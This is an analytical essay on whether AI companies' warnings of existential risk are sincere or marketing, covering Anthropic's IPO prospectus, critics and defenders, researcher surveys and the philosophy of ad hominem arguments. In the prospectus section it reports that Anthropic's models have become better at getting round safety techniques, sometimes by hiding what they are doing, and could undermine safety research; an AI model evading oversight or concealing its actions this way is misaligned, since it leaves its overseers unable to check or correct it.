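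The fullest version of this argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes back to March 2023, when Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. Politicians were then discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. He argues that by warning of the end of civilisation, executives made those problems look small and could claim that only the systems' makers could control them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech that September, praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later, and went on to push for weakening the Act.

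Some of Kayser-Bril's argument holds up. None of the executives who signed the March letter stopped work, and Musk registered his own AI company that same month. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, which counts against a theory about their strategy. Kayser-Bril also says that earlier policy documents, such as one from the US government in 2016, never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But the Obama White House's main report on AI that year described a future in which superintelligent machines left humans extinct, and then advised that such worries should have little effect on current policy.

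The timing in Europe also counts against the idea that AI companies can escape regulation by talking about the distant future. While politicians were talking most about catastrophe, negotiators added new duties to the AI Act for the makers of the largest models, including a duty to assess "systemic" risks. The Commission proposed its main package to loosen the Act in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech. The survey experiments also found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

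It is also getting harder to tell which warnings are about the future. ABC News lists "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the awkward subjects that the companies would rather avoid, but those incidents are also the companies' main evidence for their warnings. Shoker's military example still holds, because a company that spends a week discussing rogue software can avoid discussing which army is using its product.

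### The careful company must lead

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about safety. The company has always argued that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it is better for careful people to be among the leaders, since they can do safety research on the best models and set standards for the rest. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". By this argument, a warning about AI is also a reason to buy from Anthropic, because every subscription helps the careful company keep up.

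Anthropic also makes this argument to investors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* quotes a draft of the company's share prospectus, which describes trustworthy AI as a collective responsibility and says "the market will reward it". In the published version, the founders present the company as an attempt to gain AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers. The argument also helps the founders keep control. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, a single special share gives them a combined 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, complains that the company seems to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. Anthropic can answer that it needs protection from shareholders in order to be careful, which would be harder for a company with a harmless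 product to argue.

The argument depends on two claims that outsiders can't easily check. The first is that other companies would have advanced just as fast without Anthropic. But a strong new competitor usually speeds up a race, and in June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks. The second is that the careful company will stay careful while it competes. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety may not keep up. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that is losing allies in the AI safety movement that helped create it.

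Coxon's resignation attacked this argument from inside, but ABC News reports that the companies used his post to advertise their own safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders. If a company can use even an accusation of recklessness to present itself as careful, its warnings are very weak evidence of how careful it is. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and check its models, would provide better evidence.

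### Why not deny it, as the tobacco companies did?

Kayser-Bril's best point is that AI companies say in public that their product might end civilisation, while the cigarette, nuclear power and social media industries disputed or played down the dangers of theirs. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because scientific findings about smoking might lead the government to restrict it. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them. The nuclear power industry always played down the chance of an accident or its likely size. In a March 2026 court case over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube testified that the evidence was too weak to blame the products.

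A cigarette warning loses the company customers, because smokers who believe it can protect themselves by quitting. Cancelling an AI subscription doesn't protect someone who believes that AI might kill everyone, so she might as well keep it and push for political action.

Electricity customers are not paying for a reactor's ability to melt down, but with AI the same skill can be both what customers pay for and what makes the product dangerous. The arms trade is a closer comparison, since missile manufacturers openly sell their missiles' explosive power.

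The clearest difference is that nobody can yet sue over human extinction. When people can sue, AI companies behave much more like other companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and blamed his misuse of it. Kayser-Bril could fairly cite this case as support, because OpenAI contests a particular harm in court while admitting that AI poses an enormous danger in general.

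AI companies may also have no need to deny the danger, because President Trump already does. He has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. A denial from the companies would add little, and it would annoy the many AI researchers they want to hire who share the fear.

The strategy of warning about one's own work is older than Kayser-Bril thinks. In 1974 a group of leading biologists publicly asked colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the hazards, and the guidelines that followed left much of the control with scientists. Even in the tobacco industry, one company stood to gain from regulation of its own product. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put cigarettes under the US Food and Drug Administration, and its rivals nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the leading brand.

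### What the warnings cost

The US government has treated Anthropic worse than any other large AI company, though Anthropic's warnings are only part of the reason. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The August ruling is the best evidence that the government punished Anthropic for what it said as well as for refusing the contract, but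 the litigation is not over.

Other officials and executives have been just as hostile. Trump called the companies' fears a "sick conspiracy". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called them a "distraction" and said that if the labs couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". If the warnings were meant to win friendly regulation, they have not worked for Anthropic, since the Commerce Department has restricted its most advanced models.

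Public dislike of AI is the second disadvantage, though it's difficult to say how much of it comes from the warnings. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI "arguably" helped the Democrats win by a large margin in the November midterm elections because voters were suspicious of data centres. People object to data centres because of electricity bills, water and land, which are unrelated to warnings about extinction. But frightening people about AI is unlikely to make them more willing to accept data centres. Anthropic's prospectus lists local opposition to data centres as a risk to its business.

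Some of Anthropic's backers have asked for a softer approach. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes a private meeting of investors and advisers earlier that year. A director suggested a campaign that would show AI helping to discover drugs, like those Microsoft and Facebook ran in their best years. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that this time the matter was closer to the survival of humanity, and the tombstone advertisement followed. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

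Business Standard's *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that bankers who sold Anthropic's shares had their own complaints, about a rushed timetable, late financial projections and secrecy. Anthropic told some of its 22 underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, to put no more than four people on the deal. Banks in that position were unlikely to persuade the chief executive to sound more optimistic.

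Warnings can also be used as evidence against the companies in court. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups claims that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Proving that a company knew of the danger is usually the difficult part. In 1998, American states won a settlement of more than $200 billion from cigarette companies, helped by internal documents that showed what the companies had known. The states had to fight to get those documents, whereas the heads of AI companies publish their warnings as essays. A warning can protect a seller against claims from customers who bought the product knowing the risk, but not against claims from people who never bought it.

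OpenAI has probably lost more through delay than through its warnings. In September 2026, it held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, and it had also paused training of its most advanced models. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026), Altman called a stock-market listing "ill-advised" for the time being, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. These delays result more from having a dangerous product than from warning about it. They still count against the simplest version of the marketing charge, that the warnings exist to raise the share price, because OpenAI gave the same warnings as Anthropic but put off selling shares.

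### An "incredibly dumb" plot

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, rejects three of the motives alleged for the warnings: hype, distraction and regulatory capture. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls these stories "clearly false". Two of his replies concern whether the people giving the warnings believe them. The third is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" because of what the companies would lose.

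Events in 2026 support him. If Anthropic wanted to look powerful, it could publish test results and let customers try the model, as it already does. If it wanted favourable rules, it could flatter the president instead of suing his government. If it wanted to draw attention away from biased software and data centres, it could run the drug-discovery campaign that its own director proposed.

But this reasoning shows only that a plot would be foolish now. In July 2023, when the Biden White House gathered AI executives to announce voluntary safety commitments, a company could reasonably have expected warnings to get it included in policy discussions. Companies also do foolish things and persist with them. And if the public comes to distrust AI in general, the company with the most careful reputation may lose less business than its rivals and so gain market share.

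The bigger gap in Alexander's argument is that many of the accusers don't believe in a plot. Serazio says the doomsday talk is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Kayser-Bril jokes about a secret meeting of chief executives in 2023, then says they more likely saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead. A company can keep issuing warnings because they help sales, even if nobody planned them for that purpose. Alexander's point about foolishness refutes the conspiracy theory but not this version, which can be refuted only by measuring how the warnings affect sales.

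### The prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells them shares. In June it had sent a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. The prospectus is a useful test because false statements in it carry much more legal risk than false statements in Amodei's essays. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a false or misleading statement that matters to investors, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them.

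Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that "risk factors" fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, or 28%. Nolan puts the figure at about 94 pages. A leaked September draft had 80 pages of risks out of 261, so the section grew by 13 pages in a month, though its share of the document fell slightly. The prospectus for SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which listed its shares in June, had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250.

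Anthropic made headlines by writing that advanced AI developed without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says people "within our organization" share this concern. Many of its other warnings are less dramatic but more worrying for a shareholder. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could undermine that work. The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, sometimes by hiding what they are doing, and the company says its ability to measure the problem "may decline as a result". It also doubts the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

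The length of a prospectus's list of risks shows very little. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The law encourages this, because investors sue over risks that a company left out and hardly ever over dangers it exaggerated. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) explains the warning as something Anthropic had to tell the people buying its shares. But this liability does little to test the charge that the warning is marketing, because it would punish Anthropic for hiding a danger, and the charge is that Anthropic inflates it.

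But if Anthropic's models did not write a large share of its code, investors could sue over the claim that they do, because it is a statement of fact, whichever section it appeared in. The sentence about code is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than the more famous one about humanity, which is mostly about what could happen.

Mowshowitz, who has followed AI safety for years and takes the danger very seriously, thought the filing played the danger down "quite a lot". He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", treats controlling its models as a mostly routine problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. The headline sentence does use the passive voice. It describes systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with a high degree of autonomy, and it doesn't say who would allow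 this, though in many cases it would be Anthropic.

If Mowshowitz is right, it is harder to argue that AI companies warn of danger to make their products seem powerful. Investors were about to decide what Anthropic was worth, and if the company had thought that warnings of doom raised its value, it would have made them stronger. Anthropic also kept the sentence about existential risk from the September draft after a month of headlines about it, which suggests that it thought the sentence necessary or at least harmless. The admission about insurance is hard to read as advertising.

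A sceptic could take the same facts as a sign that Anthropic doesn't fully stand behind its public claims, since it makes them forcefully in essays and interviews, where it risks little, and cautiously in its prospectus, the one document investors can sue over. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators but leaves any wider slowdown to the industry as a whole. Yet Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and not to bend to business or political pressure. The two can be reconciled, since a company can test its own models patiently without slowing down the whole field, but the promise sounds firmer in the speech than in the prospectus.

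Lawyers deliberately write securities filings in dull prose, which could explain most of the difference in tone without either theory. The prospectus is reasonable evidence that Anthropic did not think louder warnings would raise its share price, but poor evidence about whether the warnings are true.

### The share sale

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic had expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share and charged $83. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, and closed that day at $97.17. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares, including all the extra shares its banks had an option to buy. At $83 each, that comes to $93.5 billion. It raised another $26 billion privately from a group that included Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Most of that group sell chips or computing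 power and profit when Anthropic grows, so their investment is weak evidence about the effect of the warnings.

The shares fell 8.5% on their second day, and before the market opened on 24 November they were trading at about $82, just below the price the first buyers had paid. The brokers who recommended them that week cited corporate customers, more efficient computing and the size of the market, and reports of their notes don't mention danger as an attraction. Investors were worried then about the whole industry's spending, so neither the jump nor the fall shows how the 93 pages of risks affected the price.

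Anthropic's listing makes it easier to test the charge that the company's warnings are marketing. Until November, nobody could see from day to day what investors thought the company was worth. Now an economist can compare its shares with those of other technology companies in the hours after each warning, whether an essay or a restricted release, over a few years. The comparison will be messy because the company often publishes a warning and a new model on the same day, so warnings that arrive without a product would be the most informative.

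## Do the people who issue the warnings believe them?

Dario Amodei was arguing about how to prevent an AI catastrophe more than seven years before he had an AI company to promote. Alexander cites this in his October 2026 essay against the idea of a corporate plot. He says that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that outside experts worry just as much. Most of his examples match the original records, though he overstates a few. They are good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still earn money for the company that issues it.

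### Before the companies existed

On 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, five people met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded to study the dangers of superhuman AI. One was Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, according to MIRI (2014). The others were Yudkowsky, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, Stanford graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell.

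MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript before publishing it the following January, so it is good evidence of who was there and what they discussed but poor evidence of anyone's exact words. Alexander calls the group AI safety enthusiasts but doesn't mention that the visitors had come as critics. In Open Philanthropy's copy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opens by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often can't believe what MIRI is doing and think its strategy is bad. Their criticism helps Alexander's case, because a biophysicist like Amodei who spends his free time arguing about the best way to prevent a disaster probably thinks it could happen.

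In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A few months later he joked in public that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he already had more to gain from excitement about AI than Amodei did in 2013.

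In July 2017 Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. The blogger jefftk sought him out that month because he was an AI researcher who worried about AI (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). Amodei told him that the most valuable safety research was also useful for solving present problems, a view that suited OpenAI.

Alexander also quotes a podcast interview from the same month in which Amodei said he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate instead. Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the labs form a coalition. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley was recalling an old argument, and Brockman might remember it differently. But if Hedley is right, Amodei's side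 was pressing its fears with no customers or journalists present, and those fears were getting in the way of raising money.

The early record shows that Amodei believed in the danger, but it is weaker evidence about his remedy. In 2017 he wanted the labs to cooperate, and by 2021 he was running a new competitor, Anthropic, arguing that careful people should be among the leaders. He may have concluded that the labs would not cooperate. But his remedy changed as his own position did, and it is the part of his message that gives people a reason to buy from Anthropic.

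### People who left

Alexander next cites people who gave up jobs, and sometimes money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He did not lose them, because OpenAI dropped the clause soon afterwards, when the press reported it, and said it would let former staff keep their vested shares. He could not have known this when he refused, so the refusal is still strong evidence that he meant what he said. He now runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI, and thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

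Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before his shares had vested. He would have had to stay to earn the shares he gave up, but they could have made him very rich because Anthropic was about to go public. Defector's hostile essay *What If We Could Have A Future?* raises the question of whether he also gave back the money he had already made, which few people would ask of anyone else who resigned on principle.

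Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon says of his former bosses that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If a company were using fear as advertising, its leaders would sound more afraid in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, wrote something similar. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes him as saying that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

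The labs have access to unreleased models weeks before the public, and to early training data on future models months in advance, so senior employees' concern may reflect what they know. But many of them joined when Anthropic was a small company whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, and people who thought the fear was silly had little reason to apply.

Alexander's list of people who quit is also selective, because someone who leaves an AI company without being frightened has no reason to announce it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is one of the few whose doubts reached the news. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she objects that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

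But the worry extends beyond a few people who quit. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

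Most of these people kept their jobs, and Defector thinks this shows how little their fears trouble them. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. He puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a figure he calls absurdly high. He was speaking in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the series. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative, since it recruited them through its own contacts and members of safety teams were over-represented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

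Almost any worried employee could give Nanda's answer, and it is convenient for someone with a well-paid job. But people who act inconsistently with a belief may still hold it, like climate scientists who fly to conferences.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for the neural network research behind modern AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10%. When a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about that estimate in September 2026, he called it "not unreasonable", according to Prospect.

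Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also notes that Hinton quit a job at Google in 2023. Hinton had worked there for ten years, after Google bought his start-up, so he belongs with the insiders who left. Bengio is a better example of an outsider because he remained a professor in Montreal, though he too once co-founded an AI start-up. Alexander quotes Bengio as saying he "regretted his life's work", but in a 2023 BBC interview Bengio made the weaker statement that he felt "lost" over it.

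Neither Hinton nor Bengio profits in any obvious way when people buy AI subscriptions. Vanity might explain why they talk about the power of AI, but it doesn't explain why they are gloomy about it. An inventor who says that his invention might end the world is claiming that it matters enormously, but LeCun makes the same invention sound just as important without the danger, and he runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. An inventor who only wanted to feel important could promise to cure cancer and would get more invitations from governments and investors.

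Even academics do not all agree. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, knows more about viruses than Hinton does and has no more reason to lie. He told Scripps News that a virus made by an AI system would probably not work, because so many steps have to happen in the right order.

### What 1,580 researchers said

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fullest news account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The organisers wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they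 had invited by mistake.

The survey asked how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Three versions of the question went to different people at random. Of the 1,489 people who answered one version, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. These figures include the chance that people survive but permanently lose control.

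Opinion probably changed much less than the median, which rose from 5% in the 2023 round to 10% a year later. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% had done so, depending on the wording, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The average for the question above rose by about two points, from 16.2%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a different mix of people may have replied.

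These answers are better evidence of sincerity than any public statement, because researchers answering a survey aren't selling anything. But the researchers seem to hold these views loosely. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but the same chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Asked about harms over the next thirty years, 83% were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, while only 43% to 46% were as concerned about an AI that causes a catastrophe or has badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Most researchers seem to accept the end of humanity as a possibility when asked, but not to worry about it much.

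### Who chose to answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit working on AI safety, considered this problem in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online post about the previous round. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. On the 2024 figures, about 26% of the researchers invited, still thousands of people, would then have given a chance of 10% or more, instead of 51%.

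AI Impacts' *FAQ* uses figures from 2023 to argue that the distortion is much smaller. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The best argument is that people who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%. That makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result, though the views of people who never opened the survey remain unknown.

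A group that really was self-selected gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard University event on the subject nearly the same question, and their median answer before the talks was between 40% and 60%.

Some respondents dislike how others have used their answers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers are concerned, though this shouldn't be the only thing they are asked.

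Academics benefit when AI seems important, since it brings them grants, students and job offers. But they could get all of these by being optimistic, and the survey's respondents were not campaigning for either side. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Self-interest probably doesn't explain why 72% wanted more research on AI safety either, since few of them work on it, judging by the 2023 figures.

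### Who pays for safety research

The people who work on AI safety full time are less independent than the survey's respondents. Their largest source of money outside the companies has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who called the 2013 meeting, later ran Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He married Amodei's sister Daniela, who became a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and he joined the company in 2025. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has also taken money from Open Philanthropy.

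Some of the sharpest complaints about ties to the AI industry come from people who fear AI most. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has criticised Open Philanthropy's "entanglement" with the industry. *What just happened?*, an essay on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that research on how to avoid misaligned models became more pragmatic and experimental around the time that OpenAI and Open Philanthropy entered the field. On this view, the money influenced what worried people worked on, which is subtler than paying them to worry. MIRI itself has received millions of dollars from Silicon Valley, according to The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*.

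None of this suggests that anyone is lying. Donors who fear AI look for researchers who already share the fear. But agreement among a few hundred people who have read the same books, attended the same meetings and applied to the same funder is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views independently. The survey deserves more weight than their open letters because most of its respondents came from outside this group.

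### Sincere and useful

The best explanation of the evidence is selection, meaning that circumstances decide which honest opinions the public hears. Suppose that in 2021 two researchers are equally afraid of AI. One concludes that careful people should build it first. She tells investors that the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous and that the careful company will win customers' trust, and she raises a billion dollars. The other concludes that nobody should build it, so he writes a blog instead of founding a company. Five years later, journalists who want to know what the heads of AI companies think phone the first researcher, and she tells them what she has always believed. Neither researcher has lied, but the public has mostly heard the warning that comes with an argument for building AI.

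Selection continues inside the company. People who think the danger is nonsense may prefer to work elsewhere, and people who can't bear to build the technology don't apply or soon leave. The staff who remain agree that AI is dangerous and that their employer should develop it, and each sees many intelligent colleagues who think the same.

In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), the Irish writer Mark O'Connell recalls spending months, just over a decade ago, with people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity without very specific safeguards. He did not believe them, but his account supports the view that the fear came before the sales, because AI was barely a product then. He adds that their ideas are no longer remotely fringe. The Contrarian, which is hostile to the industry, accepts that there are "plenty of true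 believers", but says their view became the industry's standard one through "corporate expediency" as much as insight.

Richard Seymour's objection in Jacobin applies whether or not the people issuing the warnings believe them. As Internazionale summarises it, the risk becomes the justification for the race, since a careful company that slowed down would leave the field to careless ones. Other critics, including Serazio and Defector, accept that the warnings may be sincere. In Prospect, Philip Ball says that the technology giants have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

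David Krueger, an AI researcher who has worried about extinction since before OpenAI existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false". In the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. So the two sides disagree much more about whether the speakers are right than about whether they are honest.

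People who believe the warnings keep making them even when doing so may be unprofitable, as Amodei did when he turned down the drug-discovery campaign. If the warnings put customers off, believers like him will gradually lose business to companies with less worried leaders, and the public will hear less about extinction even if nobody has changed their mind.

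## Does a speaker's interest count against the claim?

An executive's motives don't determine whether he is right about the danger of AI. How much they should matter depends on the evidence he gives his listeners. If Dario Amodei tells them that results he has seen inside Anthropic frighten him, they can only decide whether to trust him. If Anthropic publishes the task it set, the commands its model ran and the model itself, a university laboratory can repeat the test, and what Amodei hoped the result would be no longer matters.

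In philosophy, testimony is a statement that rests on the speaker's word, so the speaker's credibility is most of what a listener has to go on. An argument gives reasons that would be equally good if somebody else offered them. According to the chapter *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, standard logic separates an argument's premises and conclusion from the conversation in which they arose, and so ignores who is speaking.

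Much of what AI companies publish is testimony, though it looks like argument. Anybody with a subscription can rerun a published test on a model that is on sale, but when a company reports what an unreleased model did in a private test, outsiders have to take its word, even if the report includes charts. In May 2026 Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a remark repeated in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The objection that a claim is unsubstantiated is useful because a company can answer it by producing the evidence, which it can't do with an objection to its motives. While the evidence is missing, though, listeners have little except the speaker to judge, so the speaker's interest is relevant.

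### Working through the sum

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and *Ad hominem*, an archived Wikipedia article, classes fallacious personal attacks as one kind of it. C. S. Lewis thought the habit so common by the 1940s that he invented a name for it. In his essay "Bulverism", part of which Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, he imagines that he has done his accounts and found a large balance at the bank. Studying his state of mind can't show whether this is wishful thinking. The only way to find out is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself". If the sum is wrong, it may then be interesting to ask why. Lewis named the habit of skipping the sum and explaining the mistake after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father make a correct point about triangles and his mother reply that he only said so because he was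 a man.

A sceptic who writes that Amodei warns of catastrophe because Anthropic wanted a high share price has explained the warning without showing that it is wrong. Some people who fear AI do the same when they say that sceptics can't face such a frightening truth.

Lewis chose a convenient example, because anyone who has the bank statements can add them up. If he had withheld the statements and asked for a loan based on his balance, a lender would have been sensible to consider how badly he wanted the money. AI companies often withhold the evidence for their claims, sometimes for good reasons, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would help other people do it.

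### The coal company's director

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote several books on fallacies, thought that personal attacks were often reasonable. In *Ad Hominem Arguments*, he sorts them into five types, two of which people who argue about AI tend to confuse. In an accusation of bias, the critic objects that the speaker has something to gain, as in "Anthropic warns because warnings sell." In what Walton calls a circumstantial attack, the critic objects that the speaker's conduct doesn't match his words, as in "If Amodei is so frightened, why is he building it?" Many textbooks also use "circumstantial" for accusations of bias. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) point out that the two are almost opposites, because the first is a complaint that a person's words fit his interests too well and the second that they fit his behaviour too badly.

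Walton's standard example of a circumstantial attack is a parent who tells her child that smoking is unhealthy and gets the reply, "You smoke yourself." The child has a fair point about her sincerity, but he would be wrong to conclude from it that smoking is safe. If she shows him pictures of diseased lungs, her smoking doesn't make them any less accurate. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, advises anyone judging such an attack to ask whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the attacker concludes only that this credibility is in doubt or that the claim is false.

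Krabbe and Walton also describe a discussion about acid rain between Bob and Wilma, who is on the board of an American coal company. Wilma thinks the reports are exaggerated, and Bob mentions her job. This is reasonable to bring up, especially if she had kept quiet about it. But if she had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have asked why she worked for a company that was causing it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma. They answer that Bob's remark puts the burden on Wilma but doesn't end the discussion. She might admit that people would expect a coal company director to hold her opinion, and add that an independent agency has reached the same conclusion.

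An AI executive is in a worse position than Wilma. Critics can accuse her of bias only when she plays the danger down. If he plays the danger down, they can say he is protecting his sales, and if he plays it up, they can say he is advertising. A critic who would blame self-interest for either statement doesn't help listeners decide which one is true. Like Wilma, the executive can ask for an outside check, meaning a test of the company's claim by someone who doesn't gain from the result. Such testers are hard to find, because anyone who needs early access to the company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

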